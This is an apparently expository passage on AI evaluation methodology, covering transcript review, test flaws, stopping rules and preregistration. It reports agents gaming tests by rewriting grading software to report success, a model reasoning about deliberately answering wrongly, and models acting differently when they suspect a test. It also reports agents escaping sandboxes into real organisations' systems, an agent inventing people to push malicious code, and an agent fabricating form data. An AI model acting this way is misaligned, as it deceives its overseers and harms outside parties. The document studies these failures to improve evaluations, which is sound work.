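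- the agent made an honest attempt
- it refused at first or in part but still made real progress
- it avoided the task without openly refusing
- it refused throughout.

In early trials the scanner sometimes carried on with the security exercise instead of classifying the transcript, so the team clarified the scanner's instructions. In a check against a researcher's own labels, 99% of the scanner's labels were correct. The check also found agents that gave up and blamed the exercise or the software, and the team added this behavior to the definition of avoidance. These figures are for one fairly clear-cut behavior, and a subtler one would need several people to label the transcripts.

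How evaluators should handle refusals depends on their objective. An institute that wants to know whether a model could help an attacker should count refusals separately and try to get around them, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. A company that wants to know what its staff will get from the model should leave refusals in the score.

Transcripts can also expose faults in the test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined 13 models' attempts at τ-bench's 50 airline tasks and found that 25 of the tasks were faulty. Nine had answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent completed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies that agents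 managed this on fewer than 2% of the faulty tasks. The team began its search with tasks that almost every agent failed, so it may have missed faults that made tasks too easy.

The logs were also useful for finding differences between models with similar scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old, scored about the same. But on tasks where a simulated customer pressed for an exception, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and break the airline's rules.

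Kirgis and colleagues argue that a test is supposed to predict later performance, and an unexpected shortcut that an agent finds may not exist outside the test. This is their reply to the possible objection that only outcomes matter. They give more weight to the objections that scanners also make grading mistakes and that long logs are expensive to read. They answer that spotting one behavior in a transcript is easier than doing the task, and usually more informative than paying for extra runs. The bank could start without a scanner, since someone could read 50 of its transcripts, including some with right answers, in an afternoon.

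### Cheating and suspicion of a test

A run can also fail to measure what it was designed to measure, even when all the software works as intended. A model may exploit a flaw in the scoring and pass without doing the task, or it may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues collected examples from other evaluators' logs, in which agents looked up answers online or changed the evaluation software so that it always reported success. How much cheating distorts a score depends on how often it happens.

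Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks, and every attempt in which it cheats passes. If it cheated on 4 tasks, it honestly completed 66 of the other 96, or 69%, so the score is nearly right. If it cheated on 50, it honestly completed only 20 of the other 50, or 40%. Evaluators have to get the cheating rate from their own logs, because a different test gives different opportunities to cheat. They should also check whether the cheating succeeded, since cheating in failed attempts doesn't raise the score.

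Marking the cheated attempts as failures may underestimate the agent, because it might have been able to do those tasks without cheating. It is better to fix the flaw and rerun the affected tasks for every model in the comparison, including those that nobody caught cheating.

It is harder to count how often models recognize a test, because a model can notice one without mentioning it. NAAIMES asks evaluators to report any mention alongside the results. Removing every clue is difficult. Dubois and colleagues note that in one safety benchmark, error messages contained a file path that revealed the test. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent had identified the institute by name even from inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software safely.

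Good behavior is harder to interpret when a model may suspect it is being tested. Suppose a new model uses forbidden files in 3% of test scenarios, compared with 40% for its predecessor, but also mentions more often that it may be in a test. The new model may be better behaved, more careful when it suspects a test, or both.

A clean result is still evidence that the model can follow the rules and usually does so under similar conditions, but it is weaker evidence of what the model does when it thinks nobody is checking. It is more informative when a model misbehaves despite suspecting a test, because it had a reason not to. In tests of ability, an honest pass shows that the model can do the task whether or not it recognized the test, but a failure is less conclusive because the model may have held back. Kirgis and colleagues cite a transcript in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned about deliberately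 answering physics questions wrongly.

### Tests that affected outside organizations

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Taylor (2026) points out in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's test. Anthropic then reviewed its own transcripts, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model under test gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems.

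AISI also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm. AISI's security team stopped the runs within an hour of noticing unusual traffic on July 28, but the activity had begun on July 25.

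AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure the most the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that the challenge had no solution within the rules. The mistake can't fully explain the rule-breaking, because agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions.

The incident also made the test a less reliable measurement. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent. This violates an assumption of the usual formulas for uncertainty and makes 10 out of 122 a poor estimate of how often such behavior occurs.

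AISI now requires a specific justification for giving an agent internet access. It is also adding tighter network controls, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported less serious cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

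These precautions make tests safer but can make them less realistic. An agent that will use the live web once deployed may perform differently on saved copies of websites, and an obviously artificial website gives the agent another clue that it is being tested. In tests of hacking ability, the risk to outsiders clearly justifies the loss of realism. In a test of whether an agent can compare hotel prices, limiting it to read-only access to a short list of approved websites might be enough of a precaution.

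### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Outside evaluators often have little time or computing power. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, and that many share a single connection with a usage limit. Adaptive stopping can save time and computing power by ending the sampling where the estimate is already good and continuing where it is still uncertain.

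Using the same number of attempts to estimate every success rate is wasteful because some rates need fewer attempts than others for the same precision. Estimating a rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 19 attempts if the true rate is 95% and 100 if it is 50%.

Checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first statistically significant difference increases the chance of declaring a false winner. If the bank compared two equally good chatbots this way, with five evenly spaced checks at the 5% significance level, it would wrongly declare a winner about 14% of the time. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues) recommends sequential testing, a family of statistical methods that allow for repeated checks.

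AISI's free tool optstop instead decides when to stop a run based on the precision of the estimate. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that the tool stops when the range of plausible values is narrow enough or has stopped changing. It applies these rules to repeated attempts at one task and to whole groups of tasks. If neither condition is met, the run continues to its planned end. The tool also requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because evaluators may be looking for a single rare success at something dangerous.

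*Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind the tool, reports that the tool removed 57% to 97% of the planned attempts in nine trials without changing the overall conclusions. The plan was ten attempts at each of 200 items, or 2,000 attempts in all, so the largest reduction left about 60, fewer than one per item. That may be enough to estimate an average, but it would miss a serious failure on an item that the model never attempted. The reduction would also be smaller for an evaluator who had planned only one or two attempts per item.

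Evaluators can try the tool without risking their results by applying it to a finished evaluation, or by running it alongside a full one to see where it would have stopped. The tasks have to be in random order, because if the easy ones come first, the estimate may look precise before the model has reached the hard ones.

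## Whether the stages must be done in order

Evaluators often go back to an earlier stage. They may find a faulty item during a run, or a failure in the transcripts that nobody had listed, and then change the test or even their idea of what they are testing. This can improve an evaluation or ruin it, depending on what they already know when they make the change and what they do next.

### The argument for fixing the target first

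The argument for a strict order has two premises. One is that a result supports only claims about the quality that the test was designed to measure. The other is that people who choose the quality after seeing the results can choose one that suits them. If both are true, evaluators should choose the quality first and not change it later.

The first premise is nearly right. It applies to claims about how often something happens, or that it never does, but not to the claim that it can happen. The bank's test of its mortgage chatbot can't show how often the chatbot is rude, because nobody chose questions likely to provoke rudeness or graded the answers for it. But if the chatbot insults a customer in one of its 1,000 answers, the bank has learned that this can happen, even without a definition of rudeness.

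Good evidence supports the second premise. The blog post *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* gives the example of predicting how widely a social media post will be re-posted. A model can be nearly 100% accurate at predicting whether a post will get at least 10 re-posts, but the same type of model with the same data explains only about 35% of the variation in the number of re-posts. The first task is easy because few posts reach 10, so a model that always answers "no" will usually be right.

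*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate toward it. Vaccaro varied the model, the prompt, the question and other details to produce 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have published any of these conclusions by reporting only the versions that supported it.

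This can happen without dishonesty. Suppose the software company's two coding assistants are equally good, and the managers compare them on ten unrelated definitions of productivity, each with a 5% risk of showing a false difference. The chance that at least one definition shows a false difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real definitions overlap, so the risk would be somewhat lower. A manager who sees a difference on one definition may then sincerely believe that it was the important one all along.

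However, the two premises support only the rule that evaluators should settle their definition before they see the results they will use to support their claim, not that the stages must follow a strict order. The danger comes from knowing the results, so managers who write their definition after the run but before seeing the scores can't fit it to them. A team that revises its definition five times during pilot runs also does little harm if it then collects new results.

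### Failures that nobody had defined

A team that looks only for failures it has already defined will miss others. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) recommends supplementing benchmarks with a few long, messy tasks, usually in real settings. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and evaluators read the logs closely instead of relying on a score.

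In their first such evaluation, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, complete Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app and the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review. People had to step in five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which had lost track of its login details.

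The agent met the main criterion, which was to publish the app. But the logs showed that it had made up a phone number for Apple's form, although it had asked for help with other missing information. A test that recorded only whether the app was published would not have detected this. The logs also showed that the agent had cut its running costs from $35 to $3 an hour without being asked.

Open-world evaluations leave much of the task unspecified, but they still need an objective. Kapoor and colleagues first recommend stating what ability the evaluation measures and what success would imply. They point to an experiment in which Anthropic had a team of agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics saw a compiler well below professional standards. Both could be right, because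 it wasn't clear whether the experiment was testing the ability to work productively for a long time or to produce software fit for use.

One run also can't establish how often an agent invents information, or whether another agent does it less often. Kapoor and colleagues accept that chance differences between runs may be larger than the differences between agents. The invented phone number is more useful as a starting point for a definition, such as "enters false information when a form asks for something it doesn't have". Another team could then build a test with 200 forms and count how often an agent does this.

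Exploration takes the least effort early on. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) advise developers to start with small, imperfect tests, while they can still shape the criteria for success instead of fitting them to a finished system. They consider reading the records of failed attempts and sorting the failures into types the most important activity in evaluation. A team can't do this until it has recorded some failures.

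### What the history of temperature adds

People may also be unable to define a quality well until they have tried to measure it. The philosopher Hasok Chang argues this from the history of the thermometer, and NYU's *Inventing Temperature* lecture notes summarize his argument.

At first people could judge hot and cold only by touch, which can contradict itself. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second. Thermoscopes were early instruments that showed which of two things was hotter but gave no numbers. People first checked them against touch, but later used them to settle cases like this one and so to correct touch.

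To put numbers on the scale, people needed things that were always at the same temperature. They proposed melting butter, the human body and the cellars of the Paris Observatory, among other things. Boiling water was more promising, but its temperature varied too. In the 18th century Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, and the water then didn't boil until it reached 112.2 °C. Henry Cavendish recommended using the steam instead, because its temperature was much steadier. In the 1880s John Aitken found that the steam's temperature also depended on dust in the air.

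Thermometers also gave different readings between the fixed points. When a mercury thermometer read 50 °C, one filled with alcohol read 44 and one filled with water read 26, although all three matched at 0 and 100. To find out which was right, someone had to know how each liquid expands as it warms, and measuring that seemed to require a thermometer already known to be right.

In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault avoided this problem by asking only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, according to NYU's notes on a later chapter. Mercury thermometers didn't, because the type of glass affected their readings. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, one mercury thermometer read 354 and another 360.5. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other, so Regnault chose air without needing a theory of heat.

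Chang calls this process "epistemic iteration", in which each stage of knowledge builds on the one before and can also correct it. If the scientists had not been allowed to revise their idea of temperature after taking measurements, they would have had to keep using the melting point of butter as a fixed point for thermometers.

Weidinger and colleagues use the thermometer to argue that AI researchers should refine their targets, metrics and instruments together. They also describe how the idea of a safe car changed. The car industry first blamed drivers for accidents and responded with driver education and licenses. As accidents continued to rise, attention moved to seatbelts and the design of the car, which led to the idea of "crashworthiness". In Europe, crashworthiness later included the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. Evidence from real accidents helped change what people thought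 a safety test should cover.

The comparison with temperature has limits. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* argues that the meaning of temperature can be standardized but the meaning of quality of life can't. Productivity and demeaning language seem more like quality of life than temperature, so repeated measurement may clarify a disagreement about them without ending it. However, Chang and Barwich (2015), in *Sensory Measurements*, argue that epistemic iteration works for all measurements, including tests of people's sense of smell.

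AI also changes in ways that water doesn't. Thermometers took more than two centuries to reach Regnault's standard, and water boiled in much the same way throughout. But AI developers replace their models every few months and may train new ones on the tests. If two versions of a test give different results, the cause may be the test, the model or the training.

### Registering a plan and using fresh data

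Evaluators can benefit from exploration without fitting the target to the results if they keep exploration separate from confirmation. They explore, write down the revised definition and method, and then test both on data they didn't use in the revision. To let others check this, they can preregister their plan, which means putting it in a repository that records the date before they collect the new data. Most countries require preregistration for clinical trials.

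Fresh data matters even if everyone is honest, for the same reason that evaluators shouldn't tune prompts on the questions they use for the final score. Suppose the bank checks 200 transcripts for 20 kinds of mistake, each of which occurs in 2% of all conversations. By chance, the most common kind in the sample will typically appear in about 4% of the transcripts. If the bank makes that mistake its new target and reports the rate from the same transcripts, the reported rate will be about twice the true rate.

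*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a six-phase procedure in which evaluators register their plan after the third phase, before they collect data. Evaluators can return to an earlier phase at any time, but the final report has to explain every departure from the plan. Carro and colleagues say registration only makes clear which decisions came before the results, in reply to the common objection that it prevents exploration. They also note that the UK's AI Security Institute has said it uses preregistration. *Evaluation Cards* goes further and asks for a public plan before anyone builds the test.

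*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) fixed its predictions, prompts, pass criteria and grading scripts before collecting any data. The researchers did not edit the registered file, even if they later found a flaw in a criterion.

*IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether models leave out important medical information, published a table comparing its registered plan with what the researchers did. They had planned to give the models no general instructions but added a line telling each model that it was a helpful assistant. They had also planned to apply a structured grading method to every answer in the main run, but graded only 245 of 3,600 that way, and they didn't run a planned check of that method against physicians. Without the registered plan, readers might never have known about these significant departures.

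A private plan is weaker evidence than a public one. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) published a hash (a code that changes if anyone edits the file) of its plan. Readers can use the hash to check that a copy of the plan is unaltered, but they can't check when the researchers wrote it, because the only record of the date is in a private repository. Posting the plan to a public registry would have given readers a date they could check, with almost no extra effort.

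Registration also doesn't stop anyone from choosing an easy target. A developer could try 30 tests internally and register the one its model does best on. Vaccaro's template therefore asks researchers to disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried. Readers still have to trust that disclosure, but researchers risk more by making a false statement than by leaving something out.

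### The cost when models change quickly

Registration takes time that an evaluator may not have. Carro and colleagues think their procedure is poorly suited to evaluations with very short deadlines, purely exploratory work and routine tests whose methods are already standardized. An outside evaluator who gets a new model for four days can't spend three of them on a plan. But the evaluator can register a general plan in advance and add the model's name and settings after getting access.

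A larger problem is that the model may no longer be available when the revised test is ready. Suppose the bank tests version 4 of its chatbot, then changes its definition of a correct answer and writes new questions, but by then the vendor has switched to version 5. If the score falls, the bank can't tell whether the new definition, the new questions or the new version is responsible. It would do better to set aside half of version 4's transcripts unread, as with the separate data sets for elicitation. The bank could then apply its revised definition to those transcripts even after version 4 was gone. This works only if the original questions gave the chatbot a chance to make the mistake the bank is now looking for.

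Researchers who use a language model to label data can keep adjusting the prompt until they get the result they want. Ordinary preregistration doesn't prevent this, because they can secretly run the model before registering. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a method that takes advantage of the rapid release of models. Researchers would register the whole procedure and then run it on the next suitable model to be released, which nobody outside its developer could have tried before registration.

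They tested this with 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings, on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, the models looked for AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, before such text was common. In the other, the models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, which should be the second day about half the time. When a setup produced a false finding with one model, it did not produce one with the next model in 17 of 23 cases (73.9%) on the reviews and 32 of 44 (72.7%) on the diaries. A researcher who registered on a random day would have waited an average of 14.5 days for the next model.

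Much of the protection on the diaries may simply come from chance. The study counted a setup as producing a false finding if it chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 diaries. A model that guessed at random would do that about 31% of the time, so a lucky result would fail to repeat about 69% of the time. The protection is no less useful for this, since weeding out lucky results is one purpose of fresh data, but it is weak evidence that misleading prompts stop working when the model changes.

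The bank can't use this method directly, because it wants to evaluate its own chatbot rather than whichever model comes out next. A government institute could adapt the method by registering a safety test before a developer releases its next model. The institute couldn't then fit the test to that model's results, though the developer might still train the model to pass.

### One error through all three stages

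Sometimes the only way to correct an error is to return to an earlier stage. NIST's *Outline* (2025) gives the example of an organization that checks only the model but calls the result system security. The details below are invented to show what happens next.

A retailer has a customer-service agent that can look up orders and issue refunds. In the first stage, the retailer's managers define security as the model's resistance to malicious instructions from customers. In the second, a skilled team writes 500 varied attacks, checks each one and confirms that the grader agrees with human experts. In the third, the team runs the test without error. The model resists 495 attacks, or 99% (95% confidence interval 97.7% to 99.6%).

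Meanwhile, the server that stores customers' conversations still has its factory password, and the refund software accepts requests from anyone on the company's network. An attacker could exploit either weakness without sending the model a message. None of the 500 attacks could have revealed these weaknesses, and the transcripts would show no sign of them.

Running more tests wouldn't correct the error. With 5,000 attacks and the same success rate, the interval would shrink to between 98.7% and 99.2%, which might make the managers more confident in an insecure system. They first have to redefine security to include the servers, accounts and connected software. Then they need to develop new methods, such as hiring specialists to try to break into the network, and run new tests. The 99% is still a sound result about the model, so the retailer can keep it under a more accurate name.

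An error in running the test is much easier to correct. If a network fault cut off 40 of the model's replies and the grader counted the blanks as successful resistance, the team could find them in the logs and rerun those 40 attacks in an afternoon. The definition and the other 460 results would still be valid. An error in the method is often between the two in difficulty. If the grader passed replies in which the model politely refused but also revealed a customer's address, the team could correct the grader and apply it to the saved replies without running the model again.

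People are also less likely to notice an error in the definition. The retailer's test team has no reason to examine the servers, and the staff who run the servers may never see the test. NIST proposes that organizations continually check and update their objectives and criteria. The retailer's most useful check would be to show the server staff the written definition before anyone wrote the attacks.

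### When to go back

The table gives rules for common findings. They are rules of thumb, and some findings will have more than one cause.

| Finding | Go back to | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The run didn't follow the protocol, for example because of timeouts or the wrong model version | The run | Rerun every affected attempt, whatever its score |
| The grader's verdicts contradict the written definition | The method | Correct the grader and regrade the saved outputs of every system |
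| A correct solution fails, or an agent that does nothing passes | The method | Repair the task and rerun it for every system |
| Experts agree on what the system did but not on whether it counts as a failure | The definition | Decide the disputed cases and write down the reasons |
| A serious failure fits none of the criteria | The definition | Add a criterion and test it on fresh data |
| Two sound methods consistently rank the systems differently | The definition | Check whether they measure different qualities, such as speed and code quality |
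| The system passes, but users keep reporting the problem | The method first, then the definition | Check whether the items resemble real use, then whether the definition covers the complaint |

A disappointing score is a good reason to look for errors in a test, but not in itself a reason to change the test. Evaluators should look just as hard for errors when the score is pleasing, or they will correct only the ones that hurt the system they favor. Before making a change, evaluators can describe it to a colleague who doesn't know which system it would help. If the colleague sees no reason for it, the team should probably leave the test alone.

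When evaluators change a definition, they should give it a new version number, record what prompted the change, and keep the old result alongside the new one. They shouldn't plot scores from the two definitions together as if they measured the same thing. If they can still regrade the old outputs under the new definition, they can find out how much of any difference in scores comes from the change in definition.

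Going back also takes time, which is wasted if a better definition couldn't change the decision. If one of the software company's assistants deletes a customer's database during a pilot run, and the managers confirm from the logs that the test wasn't at fault, they can reject that assistant without first agreeing on a definition of productivity.
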